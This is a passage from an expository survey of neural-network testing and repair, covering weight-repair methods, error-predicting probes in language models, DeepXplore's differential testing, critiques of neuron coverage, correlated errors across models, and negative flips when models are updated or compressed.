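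It is unclear how many people use such tools. Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, interviewed four academic researchers who maintain networks. The interviewees relied on general monitoring software, print statements and their own scripts, and said their tools seldom explained why a model misbehaved. The sample is tiny, but the complaint is consistent with the low scores for naming a fault's category.

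### Changing the weights directly

Ma and colleagues thought that weights could not be patched the way programmers patch code. Within about a year, Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, were doing so with Arachne, which works as follows:

1. Collect a few misclassified inputs to fix and 200 correctly classified ones to preserve.
2. Consider only the weights that lead into the output layer. For each, compute how strongly it affects the error on the misclassified inputs and how much it contributes to the output. Keep the weights that no other weight beats on both measures.
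3. Search for new values with particle swarm optimisation, in which 100 candidate solutions move towards the best values that they and the whole group have found.

The search maximises

(fixed + 1) / (loss on inputs to fix + 1) + (preserved + 1) / (loss on inputs to preserve + 1)

Correctly classified inputs usually have a low loss, so breaking one of them tends to cost more than fixing a bad one gains.

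Sohn and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose most common mistake was to label cats as dogs. They had stopped its training early to leave some errors to fix. By changing five or six weights on average, Arachne reduced this mistake by 27.5% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images, largely because the network now labelled more images as cats, including some of dogs. Overall test accuracy stayed at about 70%. When Arachne instead changed randomly chosen weights in the same layer, no repair succeeded, which is good evidence that the choice of weights matters.

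For another common confusion on CIFAR-10, retraining fixed 75% of the targeted inputs and Arachne fixed 44%. But Sohn and colleagues count a repair as successful only if it fixes at least one targeted input and breaks none of the 200. By that standard, Arachne succeeded in 80% of attempts and retraining in 20%. The criterion suits Arachne, which searches for exactly this outcome. Neither method guarantees anything about inputs outside the sample.

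CARE changes a network to satisfy a stated property rather than to correct its outputs on a list of inputs. After choosing the neurons with the largest causal effects, it adjusts their weights by the same kind of search, checks the property, and repeats until the check succeeds or the search stops making progress. It rejects a repair that lowers accuracy too much. In one task, attackers had planted a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the network give a label of their choice. CARE reduced the attack's success rate from over 98% to under 1%. In other tasks, it improved a measure of fairness by 62% on average and brought violations of safety properties below 1%.

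Those are measured rates, so a network that passes may still violate the property on some inputs. For a collision-avoidance system, a violation rate of just under 1% could be dangerous.

Provable repair gives a stronger guarantee by solving for the weights instead of searching. In the two-neuron network from the first section, let the output be y = v1·a1 + v2·a2, where a1 and a2 are the outputs of the two ReLUs and the adjustable weights v1 and v2 both start at 1. At x1 = x2 = 0.5, a1 is 1 and a2 is 0, so y = 1. Suppose the specification requires y to be at most 0.5 at this input. Because a1 and a2 are fixed at this input, y depends linearly on the weights, and the requirement becomes v1 ≤ 0.5. The smallest repair lowers v1 from 1 to 0.5. With many inputs and many weights, the requirements are linear inequalities, and a standard solver finds the smallest change that satisfies all of them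 or proves that no change does.

This guarantee covers only the listed inputs. At the nearby point x1 = 0.6, x2 = 0.5, the repaired network gives 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.1 = 0.65, which is still above the limit. The repair also lowers the output at x1 = 1, x2 = 0 from 2 to 1.5, which was not required. To cover a whole region, one can divide it by activation pattern and impose the requirement at the corners of each piece, because the network is linear on each piece and a linear function reaches its maximum at a corner. A large network may have too many patterns for this.

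Repairing an earlier layer is harder because changing its weights can switch later ReLUs on or off, which makes the output nonlinear in those weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur, who introduced provable repair in 2021, avoided this by using one set of weights to decide which ReLUs are on and another to compute the values. The result is no longer an ordinary network, but a later method preserves the architecture. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies provable repair to fairness.

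### Probing a language model for its own mistakes

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each layer it represents each token by a list of activations, called a hidden state. Researchers can collect hidden states from questions that the model answers rightly and wrongly and look for a difference, much as DeepFault does. But instead of scoring neurons one by one, they usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that weighs all the activations together:

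probability of an error = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the hidden state. Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b but doesn't change the model. The weights define a direction, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the higher the probe's estimated probability of an error.

*LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical recipe for a probe that judges answers:

1. Pair each question with one correct answer and one incorrect answer, preferably a wrong answer that the model itself gave.
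2. Feed each pair to the model and save the hidden state of the last token at every layer.
3. Train a separate probe for each layer to predict which answers are correct.
4. Choose the layer whose probe does best on a development set, and test that probe on other questions.

A probe can also use the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything, to predict whether the answer will be wrong. The system could then look something up or call a person instead of answering.

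The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On 444 programming tasks from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, the probe in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reached 0.881 at predicting whether the model's first attempt would pass the tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the study first removed everything in the hidden states that depends linearly on length. The probe may still be detecting hard problems by their subject or style, which would be useful but would reveal little about what goes wrong inside the model.

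### How well probes transfer

A probe trained on one collection of questions often does worse on another. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, measured this with Google's small open model Gemma-3-4B. They used nine collections of medical questions (5,848 items) and five of reading comprehension (3,235 items), and read a hidden state of 2,560 numbers just before the answer began. Average AUROC was:

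| Training data for the probe | Medical | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the test | 0.624 | 0.759 |
| One other collection | 0.558 | 0.709 |
| All other collections, 2,560 numbers | 0.627 | 0.763 |
| All other collections, 250 random numbers | 0.678 | 0.788 |
| All other collections, 250 top-ranked numbers | 0.689 | 0.807 |

A probe trained on medical questions and tested on reading comprehension, or the reverse, did no better than chance, with averages of 0.500 and 0.489.

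Jafar and colleagues chose the 250 numbers by scoring each one on how strongly it separates right answers from wrong ones, which is essentially a suspiciousness score. But the last two rows of the table show that numbers chosen at random did almost as well. On the medical questions, the ranking added only 0.012 (95% interval −0.018 to 0.040), so most of the improvement came from using fewer numbers. The table also shows the best of several rankings for each type of question, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

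Ranking helps so little because whether a neuron looks "suspicious" depends on the questions as well as on the neuron. In a further check, only 10.7% of the numbers selected by the best medical ranking differed in the same direction between right and wrong answers in all eight training collections. The rest were higher for wrong answers in some collections and for right answers in others.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, report a similar limit with a simpler method. They take 50 questions, subtract the average hidden state for the wrong answers from the hidden state for the right one, and average the differences. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they pick the option that lies furthest along this direction. The usual alternative is to pick the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science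 questions, the results were:

| Model | Highest probability | Correctness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 66.5% |

Subtracting the hidden state for a blank answer instead gave a direction that mostly captured the presence of any answer, and Gemma's accuracy fell to 27.6%. A direction from ARC-Challenge also helped on school biology questions but not on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In the Llama and Qwen models above, the directions for the three tasks were nearly perpendicular to one another, so there was no single direction for correctness.

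These gains call for some caution, partly because the direction used 50 labelled examples from the benchmark while the probability baseline used none. When judging single answers instead of choosing among several, the direction reached an AUROC of only 0.693, against 0.578 for probability. The paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests nearly the opposite conclusion.

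### Whether changing hidden states corrects answers

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that a probe tests whether information is present in a hidden state, not whether the model uses it. Suspiciousness scores have the same weakness, and the remedy is again to intervene. One way is steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model writes, and then checking whether the answers improve.

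There is little evidence so far that shifting activations along a correctness direction fixes a model's errors. Armstrong and colleagues use their directions only to choose among given answers. They cite earlier work by Li and colleagues, who shifted activations along directions for truthfulness to change a model's responses on TruthfulQA. Many of those questions invite the same kind of mistake, repeating a popular myth, so one shift might help with many of them. It is harder to see how one shift could fix factual or mathematical errors, because adding the same list of numbers to every hidden state cannot supply the capital of Australia in one case and the product of two numbers in another. At best, it might make the model use information it already represents.

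Copying a complete hidden state from another run, called patching, can supply such specific information. It closely resembles what Zeller did with program memory. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies patching to models that reason in writing before they answer. It takes hidden states from the written reasoning and tests whether patching each one in recovers the answer. Over 25 tasks and 9,120 questions, 17% of the states did so in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama, the share ranged from 4% on a task about geometric shapes to 47% on true-or-false logic. The highest figures are the least impressive, because when a question has two possible answers, a patch that merely disturbs the model can produce the right one by chance.

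## Using several models to check one another

Comparing activations on right and wrong answers requires someone to label the answers first. Labels are expensive, and even experts struggle to label some inputs. A security analyst, for example, often can't tell whether a file is malicious without running it. Differential testing uses other models in place of labels. If one network steers left and another steers right on the same stretch of road, at least one has probably made a mistake. The other model can be a competitor's product, a network of a different design, or an earlier version of the same network, in which case some of the disagreements will be negative flips.

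### How DeepXplore finds disagreements

Good models agree on most ordinary inputs, so testers could wait a long time for a disagreement. The tool that Pei, Cao and colleagues presented in *DeepXplore* (2017) creates disagreements instead. It needs at least two trained networks for the same task, access to their weights, and a supply of unlabelled inputs. It works as follows:

1. Take a seed input that all the models assign to the same class, c.
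2. Pick one model, j, at random. The search will try to make this model deviate from the others.
3. Pick a neuron n that no test so far has activated, and compute the gradient of the objective below with respect to the input. The gradient gives the direction in which small changes to the input raise the objective fastest.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the changed input stays realistic, and take a small step in that direction.
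5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until model j and the others predict different classes. Save the input, record which neurons it activated, and go on to the next seed.

Training a network uses almost the same calculation, but it changes the weights and leaves the input alone. The objective is

objective(x) = Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ1·Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ2·fₙ(x)

where the sum runs over every model k except j.

- Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c. The sum keeps the other models confident in the original class.
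- −λ1·Fⱼ(x)[c] rewards a lower probability for that class in model j. A larger λ1 puts more weight on making j deviate.
- fₙ(x) is the activation of neuron n, so the last term pushes the search towards unused parts of the network. A larger λ2 gives this more weight.

Suppose three models each give "car" a probability of 0.9. With λ1 = 1 and the neuron term left out, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker version of the photograph lowers the probabilities to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, the objective rises to 1.3, so the search moves towards the darker image even though all three probabilities have fallen. Pei and colleagues included the neuron term because a search for disagreement alone might keep finding variants of one mistake.

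The constraints in step 4 depend on the data. For images, DeepXplore can brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, cover one rectangle, or add several tiny black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, it can only add entries to the manifest, the file that lists the permissions an app requests, because removing entries might break the app.

### What the search found

The experiments covered five datasets, with three networks for each:

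| Dataset | Task | Networks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Recognise digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 52–268 |
| ImageNet | Recognise objects in photographs | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 | 14,888–94,059 |
| Udacity driving data | Choose a steering angle | Three variants of Nvidia's DAVE-2 | 844–1,560 |
| Contagio/VirusTotal | Detect malicious PDFs | Two to four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 402–802 |
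| Drebin | Detect malicious Android apps | Two hidden layers of various sizes | 102–402 |

From 2,000 seeds per run, DeepXplore found thousands of inputs on which the models disagreed. On average, it produced one within a second on a laptop. One driving network correctly turned left on a photograph of a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. According to the journal version of *DeepXplore*, retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs (ones altered, usually imperceptibly, to fool a network).

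Pei and colleagues count each disagreement as an error by some model. This is reasonable if the changed input still has a clear right answer, but the constraints do not guarantee that it does. For example, a black rectangle over the lower left of a white 8 on a black background can make it look like a 9.

The choice of models also limits what the search can find. The three driving networks are variants of one design, and Pei and colleagues trained them all on the same data, so they may well share mistakes that the comparison cannot detect. Even if the search finds no disagreement, the models may still differ on inputs it never reached, and ruling that out requires a proof that they agree.

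### Neuron coverage and its critics

DeepXplore also introduced a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. For a set of inputs T and a threshold t,

neuron coverage = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t on at least one input in T) / (total number of neurons)

The formula in the 2017 paper has "for all" inputs instead of "at least one", but the accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.

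Pei and colleagues meant neuron coverage to replace code coverage. In their experiments, ten random test inputs executed 100% of the code but never covered more than 34% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. DeepXplore's inputs achieved about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. Pei and colleagues also found that two digits of the same class activate more neurons in common than two digits of different classes, and concluded that coverage reflects how many of the network's learned rules a test set exercises. This is weak support for the measure because it shows only that varied inputs raise coverage, and a tester needs to know whether higher coverage exposes more faults.

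The two-neuron network from the first section shows how coarse the measure is. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0, both h1 and h2 equal 1, so this one test activates both neurons and gives 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. But it exercises only one of the four activation patterns, so it would miss a fault that appears when the first neuron is on and the second is off.

The same thing happens in larger networks. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons, and reports that faulty behaviour on unusual inputs still turns up after coverage reaches 100%. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold and the network, which makes the contrast with DeepXplore's 34% less surprising. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. In Weiss and Tonella's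 later comparison of ways to choose images for retraining, some methods based on neuron activation did worse than random selection.

Other researchers responded with finer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines several of them:

- k-multisection coverage divides the range of values that each neuron took on the training data into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach.
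- Neuron boundary coverage counts how often the tests push neurons above or below that range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper side.
- Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.

A stricter family of coverage criteria adapts one from safety-critical software. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes one member, which checks whether the tests show that a sign change in one neuron independently changes the sign of a neuron in the adjacent layer. Surprise adequacy instead measures how much a test input differs from the training data. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool, DNNCov, that computes neuron coverage and five of the structural alternatives.

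These measures are harder to satisfy than neuron coverage, but that alone does not make them better at finding faults. A coverage figure can show that a test set leaves much of a network unused, but it is poor evidence that the network is safe.

### Who is wrong, and what if both are?

When models disagree, differential testing does not show which one is wrong. As with compilers, it also misses any mistake that all the models share.

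Sometimes it is enough to know that two programs disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions a Swedish railway system that ran two signalling programs and switched the lights to red whenever their results differed. Many machine-learning systems have no such safe default, so they need a person or a third model to settle the disagreement.

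Shared mistakes are the more serious problem, and their frequency depends on how strongly the models' errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for this. (Jana is also one of the researchers behind DeepXplore.) If the models' error rates are p1 and p2 and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1))·√(p2(1 − p2))

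For two models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table applies this formula to 1,000 inputs with two possible answers, so each model makes 100 errors.

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong | Models disagree | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 90% |
| 0.28 | 35 | 130 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

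If two models are each wrong on 10% of inputs and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of inputs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%. The models also disagree less often as the correlation rises, so a tester may conclude that they have improved when the check has only become weaker.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers had already tried to rely on independence with N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, joint failures should be extremely rare.

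Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

The versions were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to the calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

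One shared fault involved checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame such faults on the difficulty of the problem, not on the specification. They also say that the result may not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming may still be useful if engineers do not assume independence. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements.

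Their conclusion is supported by a recent repetition with AI coding agents, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026). The agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, wrote 69 programs from the same specification, and 48 passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs had the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle through all three, although a smaller circle is enough when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in all three languages and across several companies' agents.

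Ron and colleagues nevertheless found that voting helped. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. The others averaged about 173 failures. The worst group still failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs make.

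### Correlated errors in language models

Language models share much of their training data and many of their methods, so they are likely to share mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

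Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Better models may therefore not be better at checking one another. Shared errors also distort evaluations in which one model grades another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that graders overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

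Choosing models from different families seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and used linear probes to read the judgements from the models' activations. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. Accuracy mattered more. Probes produced fewer shared errors than the models' written answers because they made fewer errors overall, even though their errors were at least as correlated.

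The same study describes a way to detect some shared errors without labels. It pairs each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both statements, they share an error, because one of the statements must be false. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The check then shows a shared error rate of at least 6%, although the real rate is 10%. It misses the other four errors because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one is consistent. For the same reason, the check becomes less useful as models become more consistent.

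### Voting among models

Three models that are each wrong on 10% of inputs and fail independently would produce a wrong majority on only 2.8% of them. Real panels do much worse than such calculations suggest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes in a panel of k models as

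effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With nine models and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of equally correlated models would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first dataset | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
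| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote could not show which one.

The comparison with the best single model is somewhat unfair to voting, because identifying the best model requires labels. On the first dataset, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so the vote beat a randomly chosen model by 4.5 points on average. People also disagree on many of Kohli's sentence pairs, and the "correct" answer is whatever most of 100 annotators chose, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. However, Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed and found that disagreement explained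 only a small part of the shortfall.

Correlations between pairs of models do not settle how well a group will do. Suppose three models answer four yes-or-no questions, each model gets two wrong, and every pair shares exactly one error. The errors could fall in two ways:

| | Model A wrong on | Model B wrong on | Model C wrong on | Vote wrong on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1 |
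| Case 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The pairwise correlations are identical, but the vote scores 75% in case 1 and 25% in case 2. In case 1, all three models fail on question 1, so no method of choosing among their answers could get that question right. In case 2, a perfect method could score 100%.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives a general limit on the accuracy of combined models. If all the models are wrong on a share β of the questions, no method of selecting one of their answers, including voting, can be more accurate than 1 − β. Across 67 models, β was 5.2% on a set of mathematics problems, more than twice what a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted. That is only 17 of 330 problems, and the answer key might be wrong for some of them, which would make every model appear to fail.

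### Finding a faulty participant in federated learning

Comparing models can also locate a fault when most of them are sound. In federated learning, clients such as hospitals each train a copy of a model on their private data and send only the weights to a central server, which combines them. If one client's data has wrong labels, the combined model performs worse, but the server has no data to test each copy on.

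In *FedDebug*, Gill, Anwar and Gulzar compare the clients' activations instead of their answers. The method doesn't need correct labels, so the tool can use images of random noise. It generates these images and keeps those on which several clients, by default at least five, predict the same label. For each image, it leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining ones. The suspect is the client whose removal leaves the most shared neurons.

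Suppose neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active in client A, neurons 1, 2, 3 and 5 in B, neurons 1, 2 and 3 in C, and neurons 1, 4 and 5 in D. The remaining clients share three active neurons if we leave out D, but only one if we leave out any other client, so D is the suspect.

FedDebug identified the one faulty client on every test input in 36 configurations with 10 to 50 clients. These were easy cases because the faulty client had trained entirely on wrong labels. When only 40% of its labels were wrong, FedDebug's accuracy was 87.5% with one network design and about 58% with another, but such a client does much less damage, so missing it matters less. With two to seven faulty clients, FedDebug's average accuracy was 90.3%, but it fell to between 50% and 80% for the ResNet-50 network with 50 clients.

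The basic algorithm always flags a client as faulty, even if every client is sound, so its user must already have reason to think that a fault exists. Because it treats unusual behaviour as a fault, it might also flag a hospital whose patients differ from everyone else's, even if that hospital's labels are correct. Gill and colleagues varied how much data each client had but did not test this case. If most clients had the same labelling error, the algorithm would probably flag a client without it.

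## Comparing a model with its earlier or compressed version

When a developer updates a model or shrinks it to fit on a phone, users expect the result to behave like the original. A disagreement between the two therefore deserves more attention than one between competing products, which has many possible explanations. Programmers check for unwanted changes in software by regression testing, which means rerunning old tests on new code to see what has broken. Developers of neural networks have mostly compared overall accuracy instead, which can rise while many individual answers get worse.

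### Negative flips

A negative flip is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of all test inputs that are negative flips. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 1,000 inputs from 90% to 92%, while 3% of the inputs newly fail:

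| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The update corrects the model's output on 50 inputs and makes it wrong on 30, for a net gain of 20. More than a third of the new version's errors are ones the old version didn't make.

With the same two accuracy figures, the number of negative flips could be anything from 0 to 80. If the two versions' errors were independent, the expected number would be 0.9 × 0.08 × 1,000 = 72. Yan and colleagues divide the observed number by this expected number to compare models of different accuracy. Here that gives 30/72, or 42%.

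Some studies divide by the inputs that the old version got right, which makes the rate in the example 30/900, or 3.3%. The choice of denominator matters much more when the old model is weak. In one of the updates below, 365 of 3,000 questions were negative flips, which is 12.2% of all questions but 29.3% of the 1,245 that the old model answered correctly.

Even retraining the same design on the same data causes flips. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If half of those disagreements are negative flips, replacing one copy with the other causes new errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

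### Flip rates in language-model updates

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured five updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the new versions wrongly answered 24.7% to 29.3% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly. The lowest rate came from an update of Google's Gemma that raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points. On school mathematics problems, the rates ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%. The new errors on MMLU-Pro were concentrated among questions on which the old model had low confidence, so some of the old model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

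A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) therefore asked each of three successive OpenAI models the same 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. When they shuffled the version labels to see how many changes noise alone would produce, they almost always found none.

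| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Reliably improved | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
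| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update made the model reliably better at some questions and reliably worse at others. These percentages are probably higher than in everyday use, because Xu and Wu chose tests that the models sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Some of the deterioration was only in formatting. The last row's drop of 3.9 points shrinks to 0.04 when the scoring ignores minor differences in format, though these differences still matter to a company whose software has to parse the output.

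The repeated queries also show that flip rates based on one answer per model count many questions that did not reliably change and miss many that did. When Xu and Wu drew a single answer at random for each question, they found 175 apparent negative flips across all their comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable deteriorations, and the single draw missed another 115. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2,000 questions ten times each. Single answers flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these had not reliably changed, and single answers missed 179 of the 425 that had. The changes were partly systematic, since the new Llama got worse at physics and better at law, psychology and economics.

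The prompt also affects the flip rate. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines language models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Upgrading from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 broke 4.8% of the judgements with one prompt and 11.5% with another. Because the flip rate depends on the prompt and scoring rule as well as the model, a company that relies on a model should measure the rate on its own tasks.

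Flips also occur as a single model is developed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and Bethge (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted them across post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Post-training corrected a moderate to large share of answers in mathematics and logic, but overall it also turned a low to moderate share of answers from right to wrong. Merging the model's weights from before and after post-training did not reliably prevent these losses.

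A system that could predict the flips could send the risky questions to the old model. Sheng and Lu tried this in three cases, sending back 10% of the questions. Accuracy clearly rose in only one case, by 1.8 points on a set of programming tasks, and that result rests on five repaired flips out of 17. Sending questions back also loses some correct answers, because the old model gets some questions wrong that the new model gets right.

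### Training a new version to keep the old one's correct answers

Copying the old model would eliminate negative flips, along with any improvement. Yan and colleagues instead proposed focal distillation, which trains the new network to imitate the old one mainly where the old one is right. For each training image, the loss is

loss = usual training loss + (1 + 5c) × D

where c is 1 if the old network classifies the image correctly and 0 otherwise, and D measures the distance between the two networks' output scores. The imitation term therefore counts six times as much on images that the old network gets right.

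On ImageNet photographs, when both versions had the same design, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% but raised the new network's error rate from 30.29% to 30.47%. When the new version was a larger network, the negative flip rate fell from 4.89% to 2.92%, but the error rate rose from 25.85% to 26.53%, losing about a sixth of the accuracy gained by upgrading. Averaging 16 networks for each version cut the negative flip rate to 1.70% and also improved accuracy, but running 16 networks takes too much computation for most products.

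Focal distillation works much less well when the new version has to recognise additional classes, and in that test it reduced flips only from 8.05% to 7.07%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this case by adding a constant to the scores of the new classes during training and removing it afterwards. Because the old classes have to outscore these raised values in training, the network learns to separate them by a wider margin. To protect accuracy on the new classes, the network also learns from a reference model, which has to be trained separately, in the normal way, on all the classes. On ImageNet, flips fell from 9.15% to 6.09% with no loss of overall accuracy.

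*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits a model to one task, because retraining a whole language model takes a lot of computation. Training moves the adapted model's probabilities towards the old version's wherever the adapted model predicts the wrong next token, and towards the new version's everywhere else. On a test of everyday reasoning, the negative flip rate, which is the share of questions that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong, fell from 10.3% to 6.1% between Llama 1 and Llama 2.

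Better accuracy accounts for about 60% of that reduction. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 79.5%, and a more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind. If flips had fallen only in proportion to errors, the flip rate would have been 7.8%. The method also needs an old version worth imitating. When the old model solved only 3.4% of a set of mathematics problems, the adapter barely reduced flips and lowered accuracy from 30.0% to 27.0%.

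### Compressed copies

Quantisation stores a network's weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights or neurons. Both reduce the computing resources a model needs, and developers usually judge the result by its accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compression changes many answers but leaves accuracy about the same, because roughly as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The compressed models were also significantly worse at free-form answers.

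*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) gives figures for a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions with four options:

| Bits per weight | Accuracy | Answers that differ from the 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (original) | 49.6% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 49.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 50.6% |

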